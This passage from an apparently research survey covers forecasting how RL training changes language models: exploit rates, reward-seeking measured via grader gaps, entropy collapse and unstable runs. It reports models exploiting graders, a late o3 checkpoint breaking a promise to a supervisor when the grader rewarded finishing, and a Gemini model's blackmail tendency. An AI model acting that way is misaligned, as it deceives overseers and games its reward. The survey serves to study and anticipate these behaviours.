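| 15 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻³ |
| 25 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.011 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 |

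The first estimate was about 100,000 times too low. The measured rate at that checkpoint is uncertain, because it comes from only two exploits in around 10,000 attempts, but that could explain only a small part of the difference. The estimates became roughly right only once cheating was common enough to find by ordinary sampling. The calculation puts no upper limit on the weights, so the last two estimates exceed 1, which is impossible for a real rate.

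An error of this size would matter to a developer trying to show that an exploit is too rare for RL to come across. A run of 10,000 steps with 768 attempts per step makes about 7.7 million attempts. At a rate of 3.0 × 10⁻⁹, the chance of even one exploit would be about 2%. At the measured rate, the starting model alone would produce more than 2,000 exploits.

The estimates were too low mainly because the early exploits did not begin with thoughts of cheating. The researchers searched the reasoning behind naturally occurring exploits for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". At checkpoint 15, the reasoning behind 62.5% of the 56 exploits contained no such word. By checkpoint 44, that share had fallen to 16.7% of 192 exploits, and the first such word typically came 41% of the way through the reasoning. The early exploits looked accidental, as though ordinary reasoning had happened to end in code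 that fooled the grader, so openings about cheating could not produce them.

### Predicting which exploits will spread

Even a badly wrong estimate may be useful if it rises before the behavior does. EleutherAI therefore tried to predict whether the rate of each type of exploit would pass 10% before training ended. For each type, the researchers fitted a line to the first two or three estimates and used its slope as the forecast. They had 16 cases from a model trained on exploits and a control model trained on ordinary data. The rate passed 10% in six of them.

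They judged the forecasts by AUC, the chance that the slope is higher in a randomly chosen case where the exploit spread than in a randomly chosen case where it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Source of the forecast | AUC, two checkpoints | AUC, three checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Openings from a copy of the same model | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Openings from a fine-tuned Qwen model | 0.63 | 0.82 |
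| Openings written by Claude | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Probability of example exploits, without reasoning | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The donor's close relation to the model explains much of its advantage. Five-word openings from the copy and from the Qwen model led to exploits about equally often (4.1% and 3.8% of the time), but the model typically gave the copy's openings about three trillion times more probability than Qwen's. Claude's openings were also more probable than Qwen's, but they led to exploits only 0.5% of the time.

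An AUC of 0.90 was easy to reach because eight of the ten negative cases came from the control model, which never learned to cheat. A forecaster who knew only which model had trained on exploits could get the same score by ranking all of its cases equally above the control's. The perfect score with three checkpoints is somewhat stronger evidence, because the slopes also ranked the two types that failed to spread in the exploit-trained model below the six that spread. A random order of those eight would do this one time in 28. EleutherAI accepts that the comparison was too easy and that two negative cases from the exploit-trained model are too few for a confident conclusion.

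The write-up is also unclear about how much the model had to generalize. It describes the tested exploits as different from those in the training examples, but its training details list the 611 test problems as the training set.

A more basic limitation is that the researchers used SFT instead of RL, partly because SFT gave a more predictable learning curve and allowed more experiments. RL can reinforce only the exploits that the model produces, so chance has more influence on when they spread. The accidental exploits also matter more in RL, because the reward would reinforce them whether or not the model meant to cheat. The donor learns from examples of exploits, so the method covers only known exploits and close variants of them.

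### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

A forecaster who can't list every exploit could instead measure a general tendency that would lead to many of them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of Apollo Research and OpenAI, studies reward-seeking, the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A grader is whatever scores the model's outputs, in training or in a test. In one example, a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 answered 4 when a user asked for an odd number but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones.

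Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A model may skip difficult tests out of habit without representing a grader at all, while a reward-seeking model behaves well as long as it predicts that the grader will reward good behavior. Ordinary tests therefore can't distinguish a reward-seeking model from one that does what its developers intend, since both give the same answers when the grader rewards the intended behavior.

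The researchers separated the two by changing what the model believes. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer the opposite. A second copy read documents with the preferences reversed. Both then did the same coding tasks. If f is the style, the grader gap is

rate of f when the grader rewards f and users oppose it − rate of f when the grader opposes f and users prefer it

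A positive gap means the model favours the option the grader prefers. The researchers used harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, so that little else would influence its choice. They also compared the grader with OpenAI's leadership and with an invented European law, and compared the other authorities with one another.

The method requires opposing preferences. In early experiments, the documents described only one authority's preference, and models assumed that other authorities shared it. A model that learned that the grader likes double quotation marks might then use them to please the user. Putting the beliefs in documents instead of the prompt makes the model less likely to recognize a test. Each copy trained on about 20 million tokens of these documents.

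Højmark and colleagues applied this method to checkpoints from one capabilities-focused o3 run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favor of the grader grew from the early to the late checkpoints, while the gaps between users, leadership and the law changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had only become better at absorbing the documents, those gaps should have grown too, so the increase seems specific to the grader. The size of the increase varied across evaluations.

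They also tested whether the model would keep a promise, which matters more than its punctuation. The model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leadership that wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
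|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task, rather than honesty, multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and 68 at the late one. At the late checkpoint, documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task left the model's behavior roughly unchanged, while documents saying that it rewarded honesty made the model far more honest. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of promise-breaking well below its starting level. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made both copies more honest, regardless of what the documents said the grader rewarded.

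To check the measure, the researchers applied it to two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to reward-hack. For gpt-oss-120b, the average grader gap on one coding style was 33 points in the original model and 86 in the reward-hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15 points, according to the online summary of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The smaller increase matched Redwood's impression that the Kimi model had learned to hack less thoroughly. This was a fairer check than testing the measure on their own models, because the researchers had no part in training either one.

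### Would the trend have served as a forecast?

The o3 measurements describe a completed run, and nobody recorded a prediction from the early checkpoints before seeing the late ones. A developer with only the early result on promises would have known that the model was slightly sensitive to its grader, but would have had no trend to extrapolate from a single measurement. A forecast of no change would have given a final gap of 16 points, when the actual gap was 78. The coding tests covered several checkpoints and might have supported a forecast, but the developer could not have used a rising gap in the use of quotation marks to predict how often the model would break a promise.

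Developers using the method would still have had a warning that they might not have got from reading the model's reasoning. On separate tests for reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found explicit reasoning about graders in 30% of transcripts from one o3 checkpoint and 32% from another. These tests differ from the ones used to measure the gap in broken promises, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a model's reliance on its grader can grow without much change in how often it mentions the grader. They recommend checking for reward-seeking during training as well as after release. A developer could use such checks to test forecasts by extrapolating the gap from the first half of the checkpoints and comparing the result with the second half.

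A trend from one run may also not carry over to another. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3, whose developers publish checkpoints from before and after RLVR, but did not find the effect. A forecaster who had expected Olmo to follow o3 would have been wrong, though the two runs differ in too many ways to identify the cause of the different results from this comparison.

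Trends can also reverse between stages of a single model's training. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* measures how often OLMo 3's output mentions that the model might be in a test. The rate was about 1% in pretraining, rose substantially during SFT, and collapsed during direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It rose again during RLVR and roughly doubled over the three-week RL extension that Ai2 described. Extending the trend from SFT would have given the wrong direction for DPO, though the direction stayed the same within RLVR.

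### Why a trait might spread

A theory of which traits RL favors could help where there is no trend to extend. By the covariance rule, a trait spreads when outputs that show it earn more than the rest. That advantage changes as the model learns, and the toy model in *Physics of RL* tries to follow the change. In a single environment, meaning one kind of training task with its own reward, it gives the average reward as

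p × s_seek + (1 − p) × s_local

Here p is the share of attempts in which the model reasons about how to obtain reward, s_seek is the average reward of those attempts, and s_local is the average reward of the others. p grows as long as s_seek exceeds s_local. But both averages can rise, and each rises faster the more often the model makes that kind of attempt.

If reward-seeking reasoning initially appears in one attempt in 10,000, the model practises the ordinary approach in nearly all the others, and that approach may catch up before reward-seeking has spread. Reward-seeking can become the main approach in a single environment if it starts with an advantage and the ordinary skill improves slowly, or if reward-seeking itself improves very fast.

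Adding environments favours reward-seeking if it transfers between them better than ordinary skills do. In the simulations, the number of environments needed for reward-seeking to prevail rises as its starting frequency falls, and the relation is close to a straight line on log-log axes. If the slope were −0.5, for example, reward-seeking that started out 100 times rarer would need 10 times as many environments.

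The simulations don't give the number of environments for a real run, because their scale is arbitrary. They also assume that both approaches can eventually earn full reward and that practice at one doesn't improve the other. One reader objected that reward-seeking may depend on ordinary skill in each environment, since knowing what the grader wants doesn't much help a model that can't write the program. In that case, the model might do better to develop the ordinary skill directly. *Physics of RL* proposes experiments to check the assumptions, starting with small models trained by SFT to seek reward more often, but reports no results from them.

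The toy models of Geodesic, another AI safety research group, deal with starting conditions. The model chooses among a few behaviors and, as in Cheng and colleagues' theory, common ones gain faster than rare ones. Training changes the logit of each in proportion to

probability of the behavior × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose a model starts out using method A in 4% of attempts and method B in 2%, and that both methods always succeed while all other attempts fail. Under this rule, the ratio of A to B grows from 2 to about 11 by the time the model succeeds in 90% of attempts, and to about 35 at 99%. The exponential formula for KL-penalized RL would keep the ratio at 2 because A and B earn the same reward. A forecaster can therefore predict from the starting model's samples that both methods will become more common, but still predict poorly which one the trained model will use.

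Geodesic also considers a hack that always earns a reward of 1 and an honest approach that earns 0.8 on average. If both are equally common at first, the model learns the hack. If the hack starts out rare enough, the model learns the honest approach first, but switches to the hack with enough further training.

Under the same rule, there might be little warning before a hack takes over. Suppose that the model has learned the honest approach and hacks in 0.1% of attempts. The hack's share then grows at a rate roughly proportional to the square of that share. The rise from 0.1% to 1% takes about 89% of the time needed to reach 50%. A developer who watched for most of this period would see the hack stay rare, and a straight line fitted to its frequency would not predict the takeover.

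Real training also involves chance, because the model learns from sampled attempts. In Geodesic's simulations with small batches and large updates, runs from the same starting point ended with very different shares of hacking, depending on what the model sampled in the first few steps. Some runs learned to hack from starting points that were safe in the calculation without sampling. In such cases, it would be sensible to forecast the probability that hacking takes over rather than a single expected rate.

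In Geodesic's last example, a model that works to help the user earns the same reward as one that works to get a high score, because the two act the same way in training, though they act differently elsewhere. Runs that start with different mixtures of these motives have identical reward curves, and even a perfect forecast of behavior on the training tasks would not show which motive will dominate. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* extends this to a family of motives that would earn equally high reward, among which seeking reward has no special advantage. The post describes it as far from certain that any of them will arise.

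The goals an agent pursues on new tasks may also depend on features of the training tasks that the reward doesn't capture. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) compared how agents from more than 100 RL training sequences behaved in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that salient features drove how the agents generalized.

### Which predictions researchers have tested

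The effect of starting frequency has the best support. When Clay and colleagues made the film quotation more common before RL, it also became much more common afterward. In a 2026 study cited by Geodesic, Barzdukas and colleagues used SFT to build models with known mixtures of motives, and RL then produced learning similar to that in the toy model. The mixtures were artificial, though, and Geodesic warns that its toy models don't prove that the same effects occur in language models.

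The effect of variety is harder to assess. The framework in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which Apollo Research calls Trait Selection Decomposition, also predicts that more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward, even if the total compute stays the same. The framework's tests in RL pipelines don't settle this by themselves, because a framework can correctly account for the pressures on a trait without being able to predict, before a run, how frequent the trait will be.

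The o3 result fits the idea that RL on many tasks encourages reward-seeking, but later checkpoints had more training of every kind, so the comparison can't separate the variety of tasks from the amount of RL. The Olmo result doesn't settle whether variety matters either. A direct test would fix predictions beforehand, train copies of one model with the same compute on, say, 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of task, and then measure the grader gap in each.

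### Predicting traits from fine-tuning data

SFT helps the forecaster because the answers the model will imitate exist before training starts. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, use these answers to estimate how training will change a trait such as flattery. They first instruct a model to show the trait in one set of answers and avoid it in another. They then average the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, over each set. The difference between the two averages is a direction associated with the trait, called a persona vector.

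The forecaster then runs the untrained model on each example in the fine-tuning data and measures how far its activations lie along this direction. The model also writes its own answer to the same prompt, and the forecaster measures that too. The forecast is the average difference:

position of the training answer − position of the model's own answer

The comparison with the model's own answers matters because training on examples of what a model already does changes it little. If a dataset's answers have an average position of 2.0 and the model's own have 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the trait should become stronger. If the model's own answers are already at 1.9, the difference is only 0.1, and the same dataset should change the model much less. The difference indicates the direction and relative size of the change. Predicting how often the trait will appear would also require results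 from earlier fine-tuning runs.

Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, applied a related idea to DPO. They found that safety-related values in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct became stronger during SFT but weaker during DPO. They then projected differences in the model's activations on the DPO data onto directions that represent different values. Without any training, this predicted the changes during DPO with a Spearman correlation of 0.741. This gives a useful ranking of which values would change most, whereas extending the trend from SFT would have been wrong about safety. But a rank correlation doesn't show how large the changes will be, or even whether the method gets their direction right.

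The visible content of the data can be a poor guide to what a model will learn from it. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied traits that a version of Gemini had after SFT alone, including confusion about dates and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test. Deleting the training examples that showed such traits often worked surprisingly poorly as a way to prevent them. Engels and Nanda traced the date confusion and the blackmail largely to the teacher, the model that had written the training answers.

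For some small sets of prompts, having another teacher write the answers removed both traits, while deleting the same prompts did not. This may be because the new answers taught the model to behave differently, whereas after deletion the old teacher's remaining answers still passed on the traits. Engels and Nanda could not identify which features of the remaining data were responsible. A forecaster who searched the filtered data for blackmail or wrong dates would have found little and incorrectly predicted that the traits would disappear. Measuring activations might detect what such a search misses. Filtered datasets would be a good test of this, because researchers could compare the forecast with the traits that survived the filter.

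RL has no fixed set of answers to examine before training. A forecaster could apply the same measurement to sampled attempts and compare high-reward attempts with low-reward ones, but this would miss the same behaviours as reweighting the attempts.

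## Unstable runs and sudden changes in learning

Methods that extend an early trend work only if whatever produced the trend continues. A sigmoid fitted to early scores is accurate only if gains shrink in a regular way, and a line through the weights is accurate only if training keeps moving them in the same direction. ScaleRL's scores followed their forecasts because training stayed stable. In other runs, the trend changes even though the developer hasn't changed the reward. Some models lose what they have learned, while others make no visible progress for a long time and then improve suddenly.

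### Entropy collapse

One cause is that the model's outputs lose their variety. The usual measure of variety is entropy, the average of −log p over the tokens the model samples, where p is the probability it gave each token. If a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20%, its entropy is 0.50. At 95% and 5% it is 0.20, and a model that always chooses the same token has an entropy of zero.

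RL lowers entropy when the tokens that the model already favors are also the ones that earn reward. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derive the effect of one small update on a simplified model whose logits can all change independently:

change in entropy ≈ −η × covariance of (log p) and (p × A)

Here η is the learning rate and A is the token's advantage. If likely tokens tend to have high advantages, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. Rewarding an unlikely token raises entropy, for example to 0.61 if the 80–20 split moves to 70–30. When Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, the covariance stayed positive throughout, so entropy kept falling.

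When a model has little entropy left, its attempts at a problem are nearly identical and tend to all succeed or all fail, so GRPO has nothing to learn from. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) reports a GRPO run that had lost most of its entropy after about 175 steps, after which learning stalled.

### The entropy law

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and found that one formula related entropy to the score on test problems:

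R = −a × exp(H) + b

R is the score, H is the entropy, and a and b are constants fitted for each model and dataset. As entropy approaches zero, exp(H) approaches 1 and the score approaches b − a, which is the predicted ceiling.

In an invented example, a model scores 30% when its entropy is 0.6 and 40% when it is 0.3. Then a is 0.10 / (1.822 − 1.350), or 0.212, and b is 0.686. The predicted ceiling is 47%, so the model has only about 7 points left to gain.

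Cui and colleagues tested the law as a forecast by fitting it to the first 36 steps of runs on Qwen2.5 models, about 15% of each run, and predicting the next 200 steps. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points for mathematics and 1.2 for coding. The error in the final score was 0.5 points for mathematics and 1.9 for coding.

These errors are small, but so was the gain left to predict, since 76% of the improvement across the 11 models came in the first twelfth of training. The law also relates the score to entropy rather than to the training step, so forecasting the score at step 200 requires knowing the entropy at that step. Only the forecast of the ceiling avoids this, because it sets the entropy to zero.

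The law has some theoretical support. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives a formula of the same form, but the derivation assumes that the learning rate falls exponentially and that the final model earns full reward on average.

### Training methods that escape the law

The predicted ceiling applies only if the developer lets entropy run out. Cui and colleagues found two ways to prevent this. A few tokens cause most of the entropy loss. In the first step of one run, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Their KL-Cov method penalizes changes to the probabilities of such tokens, and their Clip-Cov method leaves some of them out of the update. Clip-higher, an older method, lets a single update raise a token's probability further than usual, which helps unlikely tokens. The table gives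 the average score, in percent, on seven mathematics tests.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with Clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

When entropy in the ordinary GRPO run had leveled off, entropy under KL-Cov was still more than ten times as high. A developer who took the GRPO run's plateau as the limit of the 32-billion-parameter model would have underestimated that limit by at least 6 points.

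*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) goes further and holds entropy close to its value before training. Accuracy on AIME 2024 still rose, and passed that of a model trained without this control. The law would instead predict a constant score at constant entropy.

Even without such methods, entropy doesn't determine the score. Cui and colleagues argue that a and b depend on the model and data, not on the RL algorithm, because three algorithms gave the same curve. Khatri and colleagues compared two ScaleRL runs with batches of 768 and 2,048 attempts. Entropy fell almost identically in both, but the larger-batch run did better on outside benchmarks at every stage. The law therefore seems to describe a family of similar recipes, and a forecaster would have to refit it after changing the batch size. Cui and colleagues also caution that the law may not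 be universal.

Some reported collapses may come from numerical errors in the software rather than from the algorithm. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes using DAPO, a variant of GRPO, to train Qwen3-8B on AppWorld, a set of tasks that involve using apps. Entropy collapsed at first, but it rose rapidly after the researchers corrected such errors.

### When sampling and training disagree

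Such errors arise because most developers use one program, built for speed, to sample attempts and another to update the weights. Both programs load the same weights, but they may add numbers in a different order or round them at different points, so they calculate slightly different probabilities.

The common number format BF16 makes the differences larger because it is coarse. The next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.008, compared with about 1.001 in the older format FP16. The errors also build up over an answer. If the two programs' log-probabilities differ randomly by about 0.01 per token, their totals typically differ by about 1 after 10,000 tokens, which means their probabilities for the whole answer differ by a factor of about 2.7.

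The disagreement biases training. Suppose the sampling program gives a token a 10% probability and the training program gives it 5%. The token appears twice as often in the attempts as the training program's probabilities imply, so it has too much influence on the update. The update also improves the training program's version of the model, and the gains may not fully carry over to the sampling program, which writes the next attempts.

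Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*. They chose 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved in 20% to 80% of its attempts, so a model trained with a sound algorithm should eventually solve nearly all of them. With BF16, GRPO's accuracy peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. With FP16, accuracy reached about 99%.

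Testing the starting model would not have revealed the problem, because it scored 29.9% on AIME 2024 with BF16 and 30.9% with FP16. The format made little difference to any single answer, but the bias accumulated over hundreds of updates. With BF16, a 3-billion-parameter model became unstable after about 150 steps, while another run, using LoRA, lasted about 600.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares ordinary sampling software with a version that reproduces the training program's probabilities exactly, to show that a mismatch in these probabilities can cause a collapse by itself. With the ordinary software, a 30-billion-parameter model improved until step 280, and then its reward on the training problems fell from 0.574 to 0.255. With exact agreement, the same recipe reached 0.753.

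No standard learning curve would fit the reward of a smaller model in the same study. The reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered, and then dropped to nearly zero around step 1,665. A curve fitted during the recovery would have predicted further improvement.

Later evidence suggests that the disagreement between the training and sampling programs causes the instability, whereas Qi and colleagues blame BF16 itself. Ke, Cai and Wang (2026), in *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, kept BF16 and changed only where the training program rounds its numbers. In all four models they tested, the default run improved and then collapsed. Matching the sampling program's rounding in only the component that encodes token positions prevented the collapse.

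This change reduced the measured disagreement by only 3% to 22% in the three models where the researchers calculated it before training. For Qwen3-1.7B, a reduction of 3.4% was enough to turn a collapse into a stable run. A forecaster therefore can't rely on the initial size of the disagreement to predict whether a run will fail.

### A rounding choice that moved the ceiling

Numerical details can also change a forecast without causing an obvious collapse. Khatri and colleagues' fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 when they calculated the logits in a 32-bit format in both programs. The lower forecast may have been right for the run it described but would have been a poor estimate of what the model could learn.

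The effect of the rounding choice depends on the rest of the recipe and on the model, so a forecaster can't correct for it by adding 0.09 to every ceiling. When Khatri and colleagues removed the 32-bit calculation from the complete ScaleRL recipe, the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well, but the larger Scout model did worse.

A trial run should therefore use the same sampling software, training software and number formats as the full run. Switching frameworks alone can change the result considerably, as with the GRPO peaks of 73% and 84%. If the developer updates the software mid-run, the curve fitted before the update may no longer apply.

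A run must also stay stable long enough to approach its fitted ceiling. The recipe with 32-bit logits became unstable at about 6,000 GPU-hours, and Qi and colleagues report that 32-bit logits alone had failed to prevent collapse in earlier work. A ceiling of 0.61 is the score that the run would approach if it stayed stable, but the fit does not predict whether it will.

### Stale rollouts

Attempts can also come from an outdated model. Sampling is slow, so many systems generate new attempts while training continues on older ones. By the time an attempt reaches the training program, the model's weights may have changed several times. If a token had a probability of 10% when the model wrote the attempt and now has 20%, it appears only half as often as it would in a fresh sample. Importance sampling can correct this by multiplying the token's contribution to the update by 2, but large multipliers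 make the updates noisy.

Moderate staleness does not always cause a collapse. Khatri and colleagues let training run up to eight steps ahead of sampling, which worked as well as a limit of four. How the system handles stale attempts can still change the learning curve. One version alternated between generating a large batch and making eight updates on it, while another sent new weights to the sampling program continuously, even in the middle of an answer. The continuous version improved much faster and had a slightly higher ceiling. Without a limit, staleness could also increase during a run as answers get longer, because more updates happen while the model writes each one.

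*Jackpot* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested an extreme case in which a 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote the attempts used to train an 8-billion-parameter one. Training collapsed both without a correction for the difference between the models and with a common form of importance sampling that limits large weights. The paper's own method, which rejects some of the tokens the two models disagree about most and trains the small model to follow the large one, kept training stable for 300 steps. However, two different models often disagree ten times as much as two versions of one model a few steps apart, so this collapse is weak evidence about the effects of ordinary staleness.

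### Answers that reach the length limit

Reasoning models often write longer answers as RL continues, but the system cuts off any answer that reaches a fixed token limit, perhaps before the model has given its result. ScaleRL leaves these truncated answers out of the update, so the model learns from fewer examples.

Khatri and colleagues found that training usually became unstable when 10% to 15% of attempts were truncated, and performance did not recover without intervention. Training with their initial recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when its truncation rate passed 10%, so they compared most design choices in runs of only 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. A different limit on probability changes extended stable training to about 5,000 GPU-hours, and a different loss function, CISPO, extended it to about 7,000. The recipe they modeled on DeepSeek's GRPO became unstable after 6,000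 GPU-hours.

ScaleRL kept truncation low by interrupting long reasoning with a phrase that tells the model to give its final answer.

| Run | Share of attempts truncated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Initial recipe, 8 billion parameters | Above 10% | Unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours |
| ScaleRL, batches of 768 | Below 5% for over 90% of training | Stable |
| ScaleRL, batches of 2,048 | Occasionally almost 7% | Stable |
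| ScaleRL, longer answers allowed | Briefly about 4%, then below 2% | Stable |
| ScaleRL, Scout | Below 2% | Stable |

The smaller batch probably doesn't fully explain the failures. Losing 15% of 768 attempts leaves about 650, yet a ScaleRL run with batches of 512 trained without trouble. Truncation also removes the longest answers, which may come mostly from hard problems, so it changes what the model learns from. Truncation could also have risen because the model started to ramble for another reason. These runs don't distinguish between the explanations.

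Some failures had no known cause. Runs with GSPO, another loss function, sometimes diverged halfway through training, and Khatri and colleagues found no error in their code. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint worked for the 8-billion-parameter model but repeatedly failed with Scout.

### Long plateaus and sudden success

A run can also look hopeless and then succeed, for example when the model almost never solves the training problems at first. With a success rate of 1 in 100,000 and 768 attempts per step, the model succeeds about once every 130 steps on average. Until its first success it has nothing to learn from, so two runs of the same recipe may start improving at quite different times.

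Even smooth learning can look like a plateau followed by a jump. In an invented example, a model's success rate starts at 0.01% and its odds of success double every 50 steps. A forecaster knows the exact success rates at steps 0, 100 and 200. The table compares the later rates with two forecasts, one log-linear and one using a sigmoid with a ceiling of 100%.

| Step | Actual success rate | Log-linear forecast | Sigmoid forecast |
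|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| 200 | 0.16% | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| 400 | 2.5% | 0.28% | 0.8% |
| 600 | 29% | 0.35% | 1.9% |
| 800 | 87% | 0.40% | 3.6% |

The sigmoid fails here even with the correct ceiling, because it assumes a different rate of takeoff. In practice the forecaster wouldn't know the ceiling either. Far below the midpoint, the sigmoid is approximately

R − R0 ≈ (A − R0) × (C/Cmid)^B

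The early data can determine B and the ratio (A − R0)/Cmid^B, but not the ceiling A and the midpoint Cmid separately. So a ceiling of 10% fits the plateau as well as a ceiling of 100% with a later midpoint.

A straight line through the logarithm of the odds would forecast this example perfectly, but only because the odds double at a constant rate. The forecaster would also need a very large test. In 500 attempts, the model would probably not succeed at step 100 and might succeed once at step 200. In 16,000 attempts, it would succeed about 6 times at step 100 and 26 times at step 200. If learning speeds up as successes become more common, as in Geodesic's toy model, the line would predict the jump too late.

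Cheng and colleagues found a change of this size in language-model RL. Gemma-3-12B never solved the BoxNet puzzle before training but usually solved it afterward. The researchers sampled the model only before and after the run, so the result doesn't show how suddenly the model learned.

A theory of why learning might proceed in jumps comes from Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They study an idealized learner that spreads its belief over all possible weights and updates it as it observes more episodes. Regret is the difference between the best achievable average reward and the average reward of a policy. After n episodes, the learner favors the kind of policy with the lowest value of roughly

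n × regret + λ × log n

The local learning coefficient, λ, measures a policy's complexity, or roughly how precisely the weights must be set for the policy to work. The learner favors the policy with the lowest total of regret times the number of episodes, plus λ times the natural log of that number. Suppose a simple policy has a regret of 0.10 and a λ of 5, while a complex one has a regret of 0.02 and a λ of 50. The simple policy has the lower total until about 4,800 episodes, when the learner's belief shifts to the complex one. Before the shift, it is almost impossible to tell from the learner's performance which policy it will adopt next.

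Elliott and colleagues looked for such stages in a small grid world, where a neural network agent learned to reach a piece of cheese. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest. At first the agent moved up or left with equal probability. It then learned to head for the top-left region, passing through the cheese where possible. Finally, it learned to go straight to the cheese wherever it was. Regret fell sharply at each transition, while the estimated complexity rose.

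This supports the predicted pattern in a very simple task. The theory describes an idealized learner, and it is still unclear how closely ordinary gradient training follows the theory. The estimated complexity rose during the transitions, so it helps identify a new stage but may not help predict one.

### Warning signs during a run

Khatri and colleagues recommend monitoring truncation during a run, which they call a reliable warning sign of trouble. But they don't report how long before each failure the truncation rate began to rise, and a warning threshold that works for their batch size and answer length may not work for others.

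Another possible warning sign is disagreement between the sampling and training programs. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, it grew before every collapse and stayed within bounds in the stable runs. Shortly before a collapse, one program could give a token a probability near 1 while the other gave it a probability near 0. But in Ke and colleagues' runs, the disagreement rose sharply as a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model collapsed and only modestly for Qwen3-1.7B, so an alarm threshold set on the first model could miss a collapse in the second.

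It also matters which probabilities the developer compares. In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, one common estimate of the KL divergence stayed nearly flat for 700 steps while the small model's reward was falling. That estimate compared the training program's probabilities before and after an update, so it left out the sampling program. The size of the weight updates was also a late warning sign, because it spiked only after the first long decline in reward.

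Checking whether each update moves token probabilities in the right direction is more direct and may work earlier. Tokens with a positive advantage should become more probable, and those with a negative advantage less probable. In the first ten steps of a run on school mathematics problems, 17.3% of tokens moved the wrong way with the ordinary software, and none did with exact agreement. This result comes from one small model, and nobody has established what percentage predicts a collapse.

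Falling entropy by itself is a poor warning sign of instability. Entropy fell in all of Khatri and colleagues' runs, including the stable ones, so a developer who stopped every run with falling entropy would have stopped even the best runs.

None of these studies reports a false-alarm rate. Measuring one would require testing the same alarm on many runs, including runs that stayed healthy. The rate matters a great deal when collapses are uncommon. If 10 of 100 runs collapse, and the alarm goes off before all 10 collapses but also in 20% of the 90 healthy runs, 18 of the 28 alarms are false.

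## Rewards that change or stop tracking the goal

Even a stable run can depart from its forecast because of the reward. Developers may change the reward between the run they observed and the one they plan. If they keep it, training may raise the reward without improving what they care about, or the model may start exploiting a flaw in the reward, which then reinforces different behavior. A deliberate change is the easiest to handle because the forecaster knows about it in advance.

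### Reusing data after a change of reward

A developer who changes the reward can rescore stored outputs and reweight them by their new scores to forecast the result of training on the new reward, without generating any more text. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used this approach in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts, about a million in all, and scored the same answers with many reward models. From each set of scores, they calculated the results of best-of-n sampling and approximated the ideal result of KL-penalized RL.

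In rubric-based RL, a language model acting as a judge checks each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. In the experiments in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), one call to the judge returns a verdict on every criterion. A developer who stores these verdicts can recalculate the reward with different weights, or with some criteria removed, without calling the judge again.

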